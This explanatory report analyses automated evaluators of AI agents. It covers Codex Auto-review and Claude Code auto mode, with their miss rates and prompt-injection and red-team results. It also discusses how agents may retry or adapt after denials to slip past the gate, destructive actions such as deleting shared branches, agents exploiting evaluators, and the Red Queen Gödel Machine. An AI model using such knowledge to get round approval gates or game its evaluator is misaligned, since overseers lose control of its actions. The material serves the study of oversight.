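| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 (91.4%) | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed solutions, so review by the same model that wrote the code was still of some use. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33. Some of these repairs may have come from trying the problem again, since the reviewer had to return a complete program.

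Choosing a reviewer only because it comes from another company is risky, since a weaker reviewer can break more working code than it fixes. When Claude and GPT-5.5 each reviewed Claude's solutions, both repaired three of the ten failures, but GPT-5.5 broke 13 solutions that had worked, while Claude broke three.

Neither reviewer in this experiment could run the code. OpenAI's shipped reviewer can, so it can find out that a solution works before objecting to it, or that a solution fails even though the reasoning behind it looks right. The test result doesn't depend on which company trained the reviewer, but a reviewer that shares the writer's misconceptions may still not think of the test that would expose them.

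## Automated approval of coding agents' actions

Codex's code reviewer comments on finished work, which is too late to stop a command that deletes a database or uploads a private file. Coding agents have therefore usually asked the user before running such commands. In 2026, OpenAI added a gate called Auto-review to Codex, and Anthropic added one called auto mode to its coding agent, Claude Code. In both, a model decides whether a command may run, instead of the user. Auto mode began as an option in March, and according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

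Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives an example of an action that such a gate has to approve or block. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion could not be undone.

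### From request to verdict

Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files they can change and whether they can use the network. Most actions stay inside it and need no approval. Deleting branches on a server requires network access, which the sandbox blocks by default. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what happens next:

1. The agent asks to run the command outside the sandbox.
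2. Codex sends the request to a separate reviewer agent instead of the user.
3. The reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant commands and their outputs. It does not receive the agent's private reasoning.
4. The reviewer can make read-only checks to fill in missing context, though it rarely does.
5. It returns a verdict with a rationale. If it approves, the command runs.
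6. If it denies the request, Codex gives the agent the rationale and tells it not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent can continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user.

The user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

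Claude Code would handle the same command differently. Ordinary code first checks it against the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or require a person's approval. Most file reads and most edits inside the project then go ahead without further review. Other actions, including this deletion, go to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the command, it examines the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic gives this deletion as an example of what auto mode should block, because the request was vague and the action destructive.

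In March, a blocked agent received the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.208 of Claude Code, the reason in most sessions is just the fixed text "Blocked by classifier".

The companies have also changed the models that judge agents' actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort at its release in April. By August, the approval model was codex-auto-review, according to Vaughan (2026), who writes a blog about Codex. Auto mode's classifier moved from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier's model stays the same within a session, but Anthropic can change it from its own servers without the user installing anything. In both products, the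 agent and the judge usually come from the same developer. When auto mode's classifier used Sonnet 4.6, anyone whose agent also ran on Sonnet 4.6 had the same model as agent and judge.

The two designs differ most in how much the judge reads. Auto-review's reviewer receives the agent's updates and the outputs of its commands, while auto mode's classifier receives neither. Without the outputs, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a list or invented it. But without the updates, the agent can't mislead it with a mistaken explanation, such as a claim that the user has already approved something.

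In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it also received the agent's messages and the outputs. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. These results fit the earlier experiment with math problems, in which a verifier that worked without the model's solution was much harder to mislead.

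### What the gates block and miss

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI.

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed in the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted someone for only three of the 720 reviewed requests, all of which would have caused an interruption under manual approval. The snapshot is good evidence that the gate reduces interruptions, but it doesn't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were harmful. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. That agreement makes the gate convenient, but it is weak evidence of safety because people approve almost everything.

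OpenAI tested the reviewer's safety mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of those in which an agent overreached, for example by weakening security settings. For three kinds of prompt injection, in which hostile text in something the agent reads is meant to redirect it, the reviewer denied 99.3% of cases. The rate was 90.2% across all the kinds of prompt injection that OpenAI tested, although the researchers often agreed with the reviewer's assessment that the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

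Anthropic's tests from March included real cases. The table shows how the classifier performed with its quick first stage alone and with both stages.

| Stages | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage examines only the actions that the quick stage has flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot block any others. It released about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overreaching actions that the quick stage had caught. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the more useful figure for deciding whether to leave an agent unattended.

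With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to adjust the quick stage, which may make the classifier look slightly better than it would on new cases.

Even a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks adds up over a long session. If errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. As with MagicSchool's judges, most of the alarms may well be false. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier will correctly block 0.83 actions per 1,000 and wrongly block 4, so about five blocks in six are false alarms. Gusto, one of the companies that use auto mode, had at least one denial in about 10%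 of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the gate is useful, but the figure would be the same if nearly all the denials were mistakes.

### Denials and retries

A gate that ended the session at every denial would therefore stop a lot of legitimate work. Both companies let the agent continue after a denial, and the rationale can help it find a safer way to do the task. In internal use at OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received.

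The same rationale gives the agent information about the gate. If the agent learns that the user never mentioned the shared server, it might delete only the local branches, which is what the gate is supposed to encourage. Or it might keep looking for a version of the original deletion that passes. Either way, the records would contain a denial followed by an approval, so the share of denials that end in an approved action can't show which kind of adaptation occurred. Wahi's prompt optimizer could use its grader's objections in the same two ways. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer but has not published how many it finds.

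Showing a blocked agent only "Blocked by classifier", instead of the reason for the block, gives it less to adapt to. It also makes a safer route harder to find, especially when the block was a mistake and the agent has no fault to correct.

Allowing retries increases the chance that a dangerous action gets through. If the gate missed each attempt with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one of n attempts would pass is

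1 − 0.83ⁿ.

This is 43% for three attempts and 98% for twenty. Both systems therefore set limits on denials:

- **Auto-review** interrupts the agent after 3 denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews within one turn.
- **Auto mode** stops approving actions by itself and returns to asking the user after 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session.

In both systems, an approved action resets the count of consecutive denials. Auto mode also limits total denials to 20 over the whole session, so at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong will reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. Auto-review avoids this by counting denials within a moving window. When an unattended session reached the limit, the March version of auto mode ended it because there was no user to ask. In later versions, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

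The assumption of independence is doubtful. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it might accept a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user's words stay in the transcript, so the classifier will probably interpret them the same way on each attempt, whether correctly or not. In the extreme case, where the verdict depends entirely on the user's request, an agent that resubmits the same command twenty times would get through 17% of the time, not the 98% that independence implies.

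besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a separate test by researchers from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, who also found many misses when it was unclear what the user had permitted.

Agents rarely resubmit the same command, though. A changed request may be safer, in which case approving it is correct, or it may exploit what the agent learned from the denial, in which case its chance of passing could be higher than 17%. Estimating the real risk requires the miss rate for dangerous actions that follow a denial in the same session, which neither company has published.

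### Updating the gate after an attack

In 2026, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode, changed the classifier in response, and had Apollo test it again. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls this a pilot for a planned series of tests on such gates. Apollo inserted synthetic harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and checked whether auto mode would block them. It then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and its recommendations.

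Anthropic mainly gave the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether the user has unsaved work that a command would destroy. Apollo repeated the test with held-out attacks that Anthropic never had access to. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

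The 2% matters more than it seems because the old classifier had caught far more attacks than it had missed. If it missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, the new one would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the other 880, or nearly one new miss for every three misses fixed. A team that retested only the old failures would have overlooked these new ones. The update was still a clear improvement, and the gain was not just memorization, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to the held-out attacks.

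Anthropic has not reported whether the changes made auto mode block more harmless actions. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Because Apollo inserted the attacks into finished records, the test measured how one update changed the evaluator but not how the agent would adapt to it.

The classifier's rules change between versions of Claude Code. Before version 2.1.203, it blocked any direct push to a project's main branch, which is the usual way to publish changes to everyone working on the code. Since version 2.1.211, it allows pushes to any branch of the project by default, though it still checks their content and is more careful with branches that trigger a release. Other updates have made it stricter, for example about disabling tests that protect security. A change in the number of denials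 after an upgrade may therefore come from changes in the classifier (judge drift). Anthropic lists the rule changes by version but doesn't give accuracy figures for each one.

OpenAI has also changed its gate because of what newer agents can do. On August 5, it released a version of Codex with "safer automatic-review defaults for cyber-capable models". In *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem*, Vaughan (2026) connects this change to growing concern about models that can carry out cyberattacks. Apollo expects to repeat its tests whenever a developer releases a new monitor or the models become riskier.

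### How people adapt to approval prompts

The person whom these gates replace also changes. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many of them. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they don't approve everything that appears on the screen. (A plan also gives people more to disagree with, and part of the difference may have nothing to do with fatigue.)

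Many people also write rules to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed broad categories, such as any Python program, which is nearly as permissive. Its wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written a rule. The share with rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off altogether. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal Codex users had similar rules.

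A broad rule approves every later command of the same kind, including those from future agents, whereas a careless click approves only one. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules while it is on, so the commands they cover still reach the classifier. The agent's constant requests for approval changed people's behavior, and Anthropic then designed the gate around that change.

The agent can also influence the gate. By default, auto mode trusts only the user's working folder and the servers already linked to the project, so it may block routine work on a company's other systems. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how users can list additional places to trust. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft this list. The draft is based partly on servers and storage locations in commands that the agent ran in recent sessions. The user must accept or discard the whole draft, but can edit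 it afterwards.

If people accept these drafts as readily as they accept permission prompts, an agent's past actions will help determine what the gate permits next. This would be co-adaptation without training, checked only by a person already tired of prompts. The saved list also contains a copy of the built-in descriptions of the user's environment, so it will not include later improvements to those descriptions unless the user updates it. For actions that should never run, an organization can add a deterministic rule that blocks them before the classifier is involved.

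### Testers against the gate

Anthropic's strongest evidence for making auto mode the default is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Anthropic paid for the study and hired the testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

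The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. They tended to miss the same commands as auto mode, perhaps because those looked less dangerous. Asking a reviewer like these testers to check whatever auto mode approves would therefore add very little protection. The programmer and blogger Willison noted that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands run.

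Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although those who worked through that many prompts may also have been less cautious to begin with.

The 13.6% figure probably doesn't apply to an engineer working on a live system. The testers had no stake in the code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. The study also compared only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how much unnecessary blocking auto mode would have added. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

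Removing prompts also lets agents do more. Anthropic found that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests than others, though they may have been more active users anyway. At the rates in the tester study, an agent under auto mode would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands as one under human approval for the same number to get through. A 25% increase in work is far too small for that. Compared with a reviewer who caught 80% of dangerous commands, though, auto mode would lose its advantage before the agent attempted twice as many.

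Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions were flagged in each mode. If both modes had the same number of sessions but the safety systems flagged 2.6 times as many under auto mode, the number of seriously harmful sessions would be about equal.

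### Comparing gates and versions

The only direct comparison of the two products comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test their resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per setup, and kept the scenarios hidden from Anthropic. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Agent | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
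| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% | 0% |

These results favor Claude Code, but they are weak evidence on whether auto mode is a better gate than Auto-review. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without a gate, which left auto mode almost nothing to catch. Auto-review had much more to catch, and prevented about 69% of the attacks that succeeded without it. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and the test used a custom browser connection that lacked some of the safeguards in both companies' products. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison was already out of date.

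No one has published a series of measurements that covers both a coding agent and the automated evaluator that approves its actions over many versions. Existing results come from different tests, so they can't be combined into one series.

| Gate and date | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | Anthropic |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic overreaching actions | 9.7% | OpenAI |
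| Auto mode, before the update | Synthetic attacks | 12% | Apollo Research, with Anthropic |
| Auto mode, after the update | Synthetic attacks | 7% | Apollo Research, with Anthropic |
| Auto mode, reported in August | Dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | Anthropic, through a paid vendor |

Only the two Apollo rows measure a change in the gate, because only they use the same attacks before and after. The sequence of auto mode rows therefore doesn't show that auto mode improved from 17% to 7% and then got worse. A longer series would need the same kind of repeated test for every new classifier, along with human labels on a sample of the current agent's actions.

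## Replacing the evaluator at set intervals

Anthropic updated auto mode's classifier after outside testers found attacks that it missed. A system can also consider replacing its evaluator at set intervals, using a rule to decide whether a new one takes over. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which searches for better AI agents and better judges of those agents at the same time.

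A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Practical versions skip the proof and instead edit an agent's code, test the result and build on the edits that do well, but the test never changes. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *who evaluates the evaluator* that these searches eventually stalled because the fixed evaluator rated all the strong agents about equally. The "Red Queen" in the name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because the species around them are adapting too.

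### One epoch

The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace is a body of code that defines task agents (such as a paper writer), evaluators (such as a paper reviewer) and a meta-agent, which edits the code to create a new workspace. The edits change prompts, tools and procedures, but not the weights of the underlying language models. An epoch is the period between two replacements of the evaluator, and it goes like this:

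1. The system freezes the current evaluator.
2. It repeatedly either edits a promising workspace or tests an existing one. The frozen evaluator scores the task agents' work, and executed tests count too where they exist, as in programming.
3. The same edits also produce new evaluators. The system tests these challengers on the anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected.
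4. At a checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with the challengers on the anchor. The current one wins ties.
5. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it for the next epoch and erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise the old evaluator continues.

In step 2, a workspace counts as promising if it and all its descendants have a high combined success rate, because an edit that brings no immediate gain can still lead to better ones.

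In step 4, the system ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, which is the value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability, given the results so far. The system is therefore unlikely to promote an evaluator because of a short lucky run. An evaluator that got 9 of 10 examples right has an estimate of about 0.64, while one that got 45 of 50 right has an estimate of about 0.80.

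Erasing old verdicts in step 5 keeps them from outweighing new ones. Suppose the old evaluator approved 80 of 100 papers by one writer and 60 of 100 by another, while the new evaluator approves 4 of 10 by the first and 6 of 10 by the second. If the system pooled these verdicts, the first writer would still lead by 76% to 60%, although the new evaluator approves the second writer's papers more often. Test results and anchor scores stay in the archive because they never depended on the old evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues turned erasure off, the ranking of agents after a replacement correlated at 0.90 or higher with the ranking before it, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

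### How much a replacement can lose

The anchor comparison can pick the wrong winner because the measured scores contain errors. Let Q(e) be the true accuracy of evaluator e on the anchor and b(e) its measured score, and suppose that no measurement is off by more than η. The new evaluator has the highest measured score, so

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

For example, suppose η is 2 points. The old evaluator has a true accuracy of 80% but a measured accuracy of 78%. A challenger with a true accuracy of 76.1% and a measured accuracy of 78.1% replaces it. This lowers true accuracy by 3.9 points, and with measurement errors of at most 2 points, a replacement can never lower it by more than 4.

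Two points is optimistic for this system. Its cautious estimate for an evaluator that got 80 of 100 examples right is about 72.5%, 7.5 points below the measured accuracy, so the guarantee would allow a loss of 15 points. The real risk is usually smaller because the estimate lowers every candidate's score. Ranking candidates by the cautious estimate gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy if they have all answered the same complete set of examples. Mistakes become possible when candidates have answered different examples or different numbers of them, and the system will consider a candidate after only five examples.

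Losses can also accumulate over successive replacements, because the measured scores change as the system tests evaluators on more examples. If the scores never changed, each winner would have a higher measured score than the one before, and the total loss over any number of replacements would still be at most 2η. In one programming run, the system made 11 replacements among only eight reviewers, so at least four replacements brought back a reviewer it had already displaced.

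The guarantee covers only accuracy on the anchor, so an evaluator can become more accurate there while becoming less accurate on current agents' work.

### Why replacements become rarer

After erasing scores, the system has to evaluate old agents again if it wants to compare them with new ones. Most runs had a budget of 12,288 evaluations. A replacement after c evaluations could force the system to repeat as many as c of them. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, the repeats could therefore add up to

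1 + 2 + 3 + … + 12,288 ≈ 75.5 million.

Instead, the checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, with the last at 8,192. The most that the system could then have to repeat is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,383.

The total stays below twice the budget if the intervals between checkpoints double, but grows with the square of the budget if the checkpoints are evenly spaced. The actual total is lower in both cases because the system re-evaluates an old agent only if the search returns to it.

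Long epochs also avoid the instability that Sarr observed with fast judge updates, and they give the later evaluators, which should be better, more time to guide the search. But the system responds most slowly when its agents are strongest. If the agents learn to exploit the evaluator just after evaluation 8,192, that evaluator stays in place for the remaining third of the run.

### Gains over a fixed evaluator

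Iacob and colleagues compared their system with HGM-H, which searches in much the same way but keeps the evaluator fixed. They ran each method once per benchmark. The table shows the best agent each search found.

| Task | Measure | Replaced evaluator | Fixed evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Held-out tasks solved | 82.1% | 75.0% |
| Polyglot (programming in several languages) | Held-out tasks solved | 71.7% | 69.9% |
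| Paper writing | Papers accepted by a panel of AI reviewers | 40.5% | 21.8% |
| Proof writing | Average score out of 7 from AI graders | 4.33 | 3.73 |

The programming results are the most trustworthy because they come from running tests, but they also show the smallest margins. The system solved 23 of the 28 held-out tasks on DeepSWE, compared with 21 for the baseline, and 119 of 166 on Polyglot, compared with 116. It reached the baseline's level on Polyglot with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, partly because asking a reviewer about a program takes far fewer tokens than having an agent write one and run it. On DeepSWE, it used more tokens than the baseline to find its best agent (587 million against 429 million).

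It is also unclear how much the changing evaluator contributed on DeepSWE. The system promoted three reviewers before it found the winning agent. Over the whole search, these three accepted 40 of the 41 failing programs they judged, so their verdicts can't have helped much to separate good agents from bad ones. The gain may have come from other edits, since 83% of the code edits in that run changed code that the programmer and the reviewer shared, or changed both roles. The gain was two tasks, so it may also be due to chance.

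Only the last reviewer was much stricter. Among the programs that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed, while its predecessors accepted 85%. But it also accepted only 47% of those that passed, compared with 89%.

The replacement rule does not require evaluation to get harder, although the University of Cambridge's announcement of the work, *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), quotes a team member as saying that "the evaluation also gets harder, and the bar keeps rising." A challenger wins by agreeing with the anchor, and a reviewer that is too strict can improve its agreement by becoming more lenient. On Polyglot, each promoted reviewer narrowed the range of defects that counted as a failure, and one had instructions to pass a program when the evidence was balanced.

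For paper writing, the difference is too large to be chance, and it doesn't come only from extra searching. After 44.6 million tokens, the system had already found a writer with an acceptance rate of 38.8%, and that is close to the 42.5 million tokens used to find the baseline's writer. However, the average acceptance rate depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. The four AI reviewers accepted between 5% and 86% of the best writer's papers. Without the one reviewer that came from the system itself, the comparison is 43.7% against 25.7%, which is still a large gap. No person read the papers, and the writers worked from the titles and abstracts of existing ones. This is good evidence that the writers learned to produce papers that several AI reviewers like, but not that they learned to do better research.

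The proof-writing gain is less certain. After a similar amount of searching, the two methods' agents had the same average score. The better agent appeared only after the search had used about four times as many tokens as the baseline used to find its best agent. It also earned full marks less often than an existing system that people designed for olympiad problems (48.3% against 55.0%).

The evidence for the proof grader is stronger because its test used proofs that people had graded. This grader was the most accurate in the comparison, and the system found it with a third of the tokens that the baseline needed to find its own best grader. Most of the improvement came from two edits, one that replaced a short instruction with a detailed rubric and one that made the grader credit correct proofs that differ from the reference solution.

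### Papers that a displaced reviewer accepted

The baseline's paper reviewer was much more lenient toward AI writing than toward human writing. It accepted 45% of the human papers in a test set, where human reviewers had accepted half, but between 64% and 86% of the papers by three AI writers. An anchor of human papers can't correct this, because it contains no AI writing.

Iacob and colleagues used replacements to add some. When a new reviewer takes over, the system collects the AI papers that the displaced reviewer accepted. In the next epoch, candidates also earn credit for rejecting them. Their score becomes

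Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4,

where p₊ is the share of good human papers that the reviewer accepts, p₋ is the share of weak human papers that it rejects, and r is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. The first term gives a reviewer a reason not to reject everything.

Based on the published accuracies, this can change which reviewer scores higher. On 100 test papers, half of them good, the uncorrected reviewer accepted 38 good papers and 4 weak ones, and the corrected reviewer accepted 31 and 1. The uncorrected reviewer was more accurate overall (84% against 80%). Under the new score, it would get 0.38 + 0.23 = 0.61 from the human papers, and the corrected reviewer would get 0.555. If the uncorrected reviewer still accepted all the collected AI papers, the corrected one would overtake it by rejecting just over 22% of them.

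The corrected reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and about 30% of the AI papers from the new system's writers. Iacob and colleagues call the original leniency self-preference and say the new reviewer is equally strict with both kinds of paper. The similar acceptance rates show that it no longer favors AI papers overall. They would be fair only if the two sets were equally good, though, and nobody measured the quality of the AI papers. The method also treats every paper in the collection as one to reject, even if it deserved acceptance. A reviewer could earn the extra credit by learning to recognize the style of AI writing.

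The researchers repeated the paper search with a different model and switched off parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The accuracies are for the anchor. In each run, that run's own reviewer decided which of the writer's papers to accept.

| Version | Reviewer's accuracy | Writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| No collected AI papers | 91.2% | 89.5% |
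| No erasure | 92.9% | 90.0% |
| Reviewer never replaced | 78.2% | 100% |

Replacing the reviewer clearly mattered, because without replacement it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's papers, and its scores could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one. The differences among the other three versions are well within the margin of error, so the experiment doesn't show that collecting AI papers or erasing old scores makes a reviewer more accurate. It also didn't measure whether either step affects leniency toward AI writing.

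Replacement appeared to help less in a similar test on proofs. The full system's grader agreed with human grades 67.3% of the time. In a control where the search could edit both the prover and the grader, but a fixed grader did all the scoring, the best grader reached 65.7%. The full system's prover scored higher than the control's (3.60 against 3.05 out of 7), but the uncertainty intervals overlap widely.

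### Repeated use of the anchor

Each checkpoint tests evaluators on the same anchor examples, so an evaluator can be selected because it suits those examples. Suppose 20 challengers are each right 80% of the time on new papers, and all judge the same 100 anchor papers. If their errors were independent, luck alone would raise the best score to about 87% on average. Evaluators built from the same code and model make many of the same errors, which reduces this effect, but the selection repeats at every checkpoint.

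*VERSE* (2026), which also searches for better agent programs, warns that a validation score can overstate test accuracy when the same examples both guide the edits and select the winner. The Red Queen system avoids part of this problem because its meta-agent receives results only from training examples that are separate from those that decide promotions. Hiding the results may not be enough, though. In *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), evolved programs for understanding video scored 2.0 points higher on the validation questions than on held-out ones, even when the model that proposed the edits had no access to the question text. The gap was 3.2 points with the richest feedback, while hand-written programs had no such gap.

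Iacob and colleagues tested their final agents and evaluators on separate examples, so overfitting to the anchor does not inflate the reported held-out results. Overfitting could still cause the search to promote an evaluator that is no better than the old one and erase useful scores. Adding new human-labeled examples to the anchor would help, but the system would then have to retest the current evaluator before comparing it with challengers.

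Even held-out examples may be too similar to the original ones to reveal overfitting. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) analyzed programs evolved for ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text. The programs were nearly perfect on held-out tasks, but on average 89% of the gain came from overfitting. Some contained hard-coded solutions that exploited how the benchmark builds its tasks, and the held-out tasks had the same structure.

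The anchor can also become outdated. For DeepSWE, it contained programs by Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while the agents in the search ran on GPT-6 Astra. Like the fine-tuned judges that Singh and colleagues tested, a reviewer selected using older models' mistakes may be worse at finding those of newer models. Iacob and colleagues also say the anchor limits what the evaluator can learn, because the evaluator gets no credit for distinctions that the labels don't contain. The collected AI papers were their first attempt to go beyond this limit.

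### A search run compared with a deployment

The theory behind the system assumes that only the agent selected at the end of the run matters. That is reasonable in a search, where an agent that exploits the evaluator for 4,000 evaluations wastes computing time and the system can erase its scores at the next checkpoint. But when a deployed support agent exploits its evaluator, customers don't get their refunds, and erasing the agent's scores doesn't fix that. A company could still use the replacement rule, but it would need checks between checkpoints. Doubling the intervals would be a poor choice, because after a year of operation the next replacement would be a year away.

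Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor's update to the underlying model could also change a frozen evaluator mid-epoch, so a team would still need to check the evaluator for drift between checkpoints.

### Updating without an anchor, or not updating at all

Two other systems make different choices about when the evaluator changes and where the ground truth comes from. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) updates an agent and its grader in alternating rounds. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) improves a judge first and then freezes it while the agent changes.

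| System | When the evaluator changes | Source of ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | At widely spaced checkpoints, if a challenger wins | A labeled anchor, reused at each checkpoint |
| DUET | Every second round | None for the updates; a small labeled set to choose the final versions and decide when to stop |
| JET | Only before the agent's search begins | Labeled records from related tasks |

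In each round of DUET, the agent attempts a batch of tasks and the grader scores and criticizes the results. A third agent then reads the work, the criticism and the history of earlier changes. It makes a few edits to the grader's prompt in odd rounds and to the agent's prompt in even rounds. The table shows the percentage scores of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 on four benchmarks. "Fixed grader" is the better of two established methods that used DUET's untrained grader throughout, and the reference evaluator is the benchmark's own scoring method.

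| Benchmark | No training | Fixed grader | DUET | DUET's method with the reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance questions | 92.8 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 96.0 |
| Customer service | 80.3 | 84.7 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Office work in Excel | 47.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Spreadsheet editing | 72.6 | 82.8 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

DUET beat the fixed grader on all four, though some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The last column shows what happened when Gao and colleagues kept the benchmark's own evaluator fixed and updated only the agent. Those results were about as good overall as DUET's. A grader that improves along the way can apparently make up for the lack of a good one at the start, but there is little sign that it does better than a good fixed one.

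The graders improved too, though unevenly. In tests where the grader had to give the better of two results a higher score, its success rate rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on finance questions and from 68.4% to 78.5% on office work. On the other two benchmarks, it rose by less than one percentage point. The finance test was deliberately difficult, because the worse answer in each pair had more citations.

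Gao and colleagues argue that the agent and the grader help each other improve. In one experiment that supports this, training the grader on finance questions while the agent stayed fixed raised the success rate by only 0.9 points, compared with 7.1 when both changed. But with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, the two didn't improve together. In customer service, the agent rose from 83.3% to 89.6% while its grader got slightly worse. In spreadsheet editing, the grader rose from 45% to 55% while the agent barely improved.

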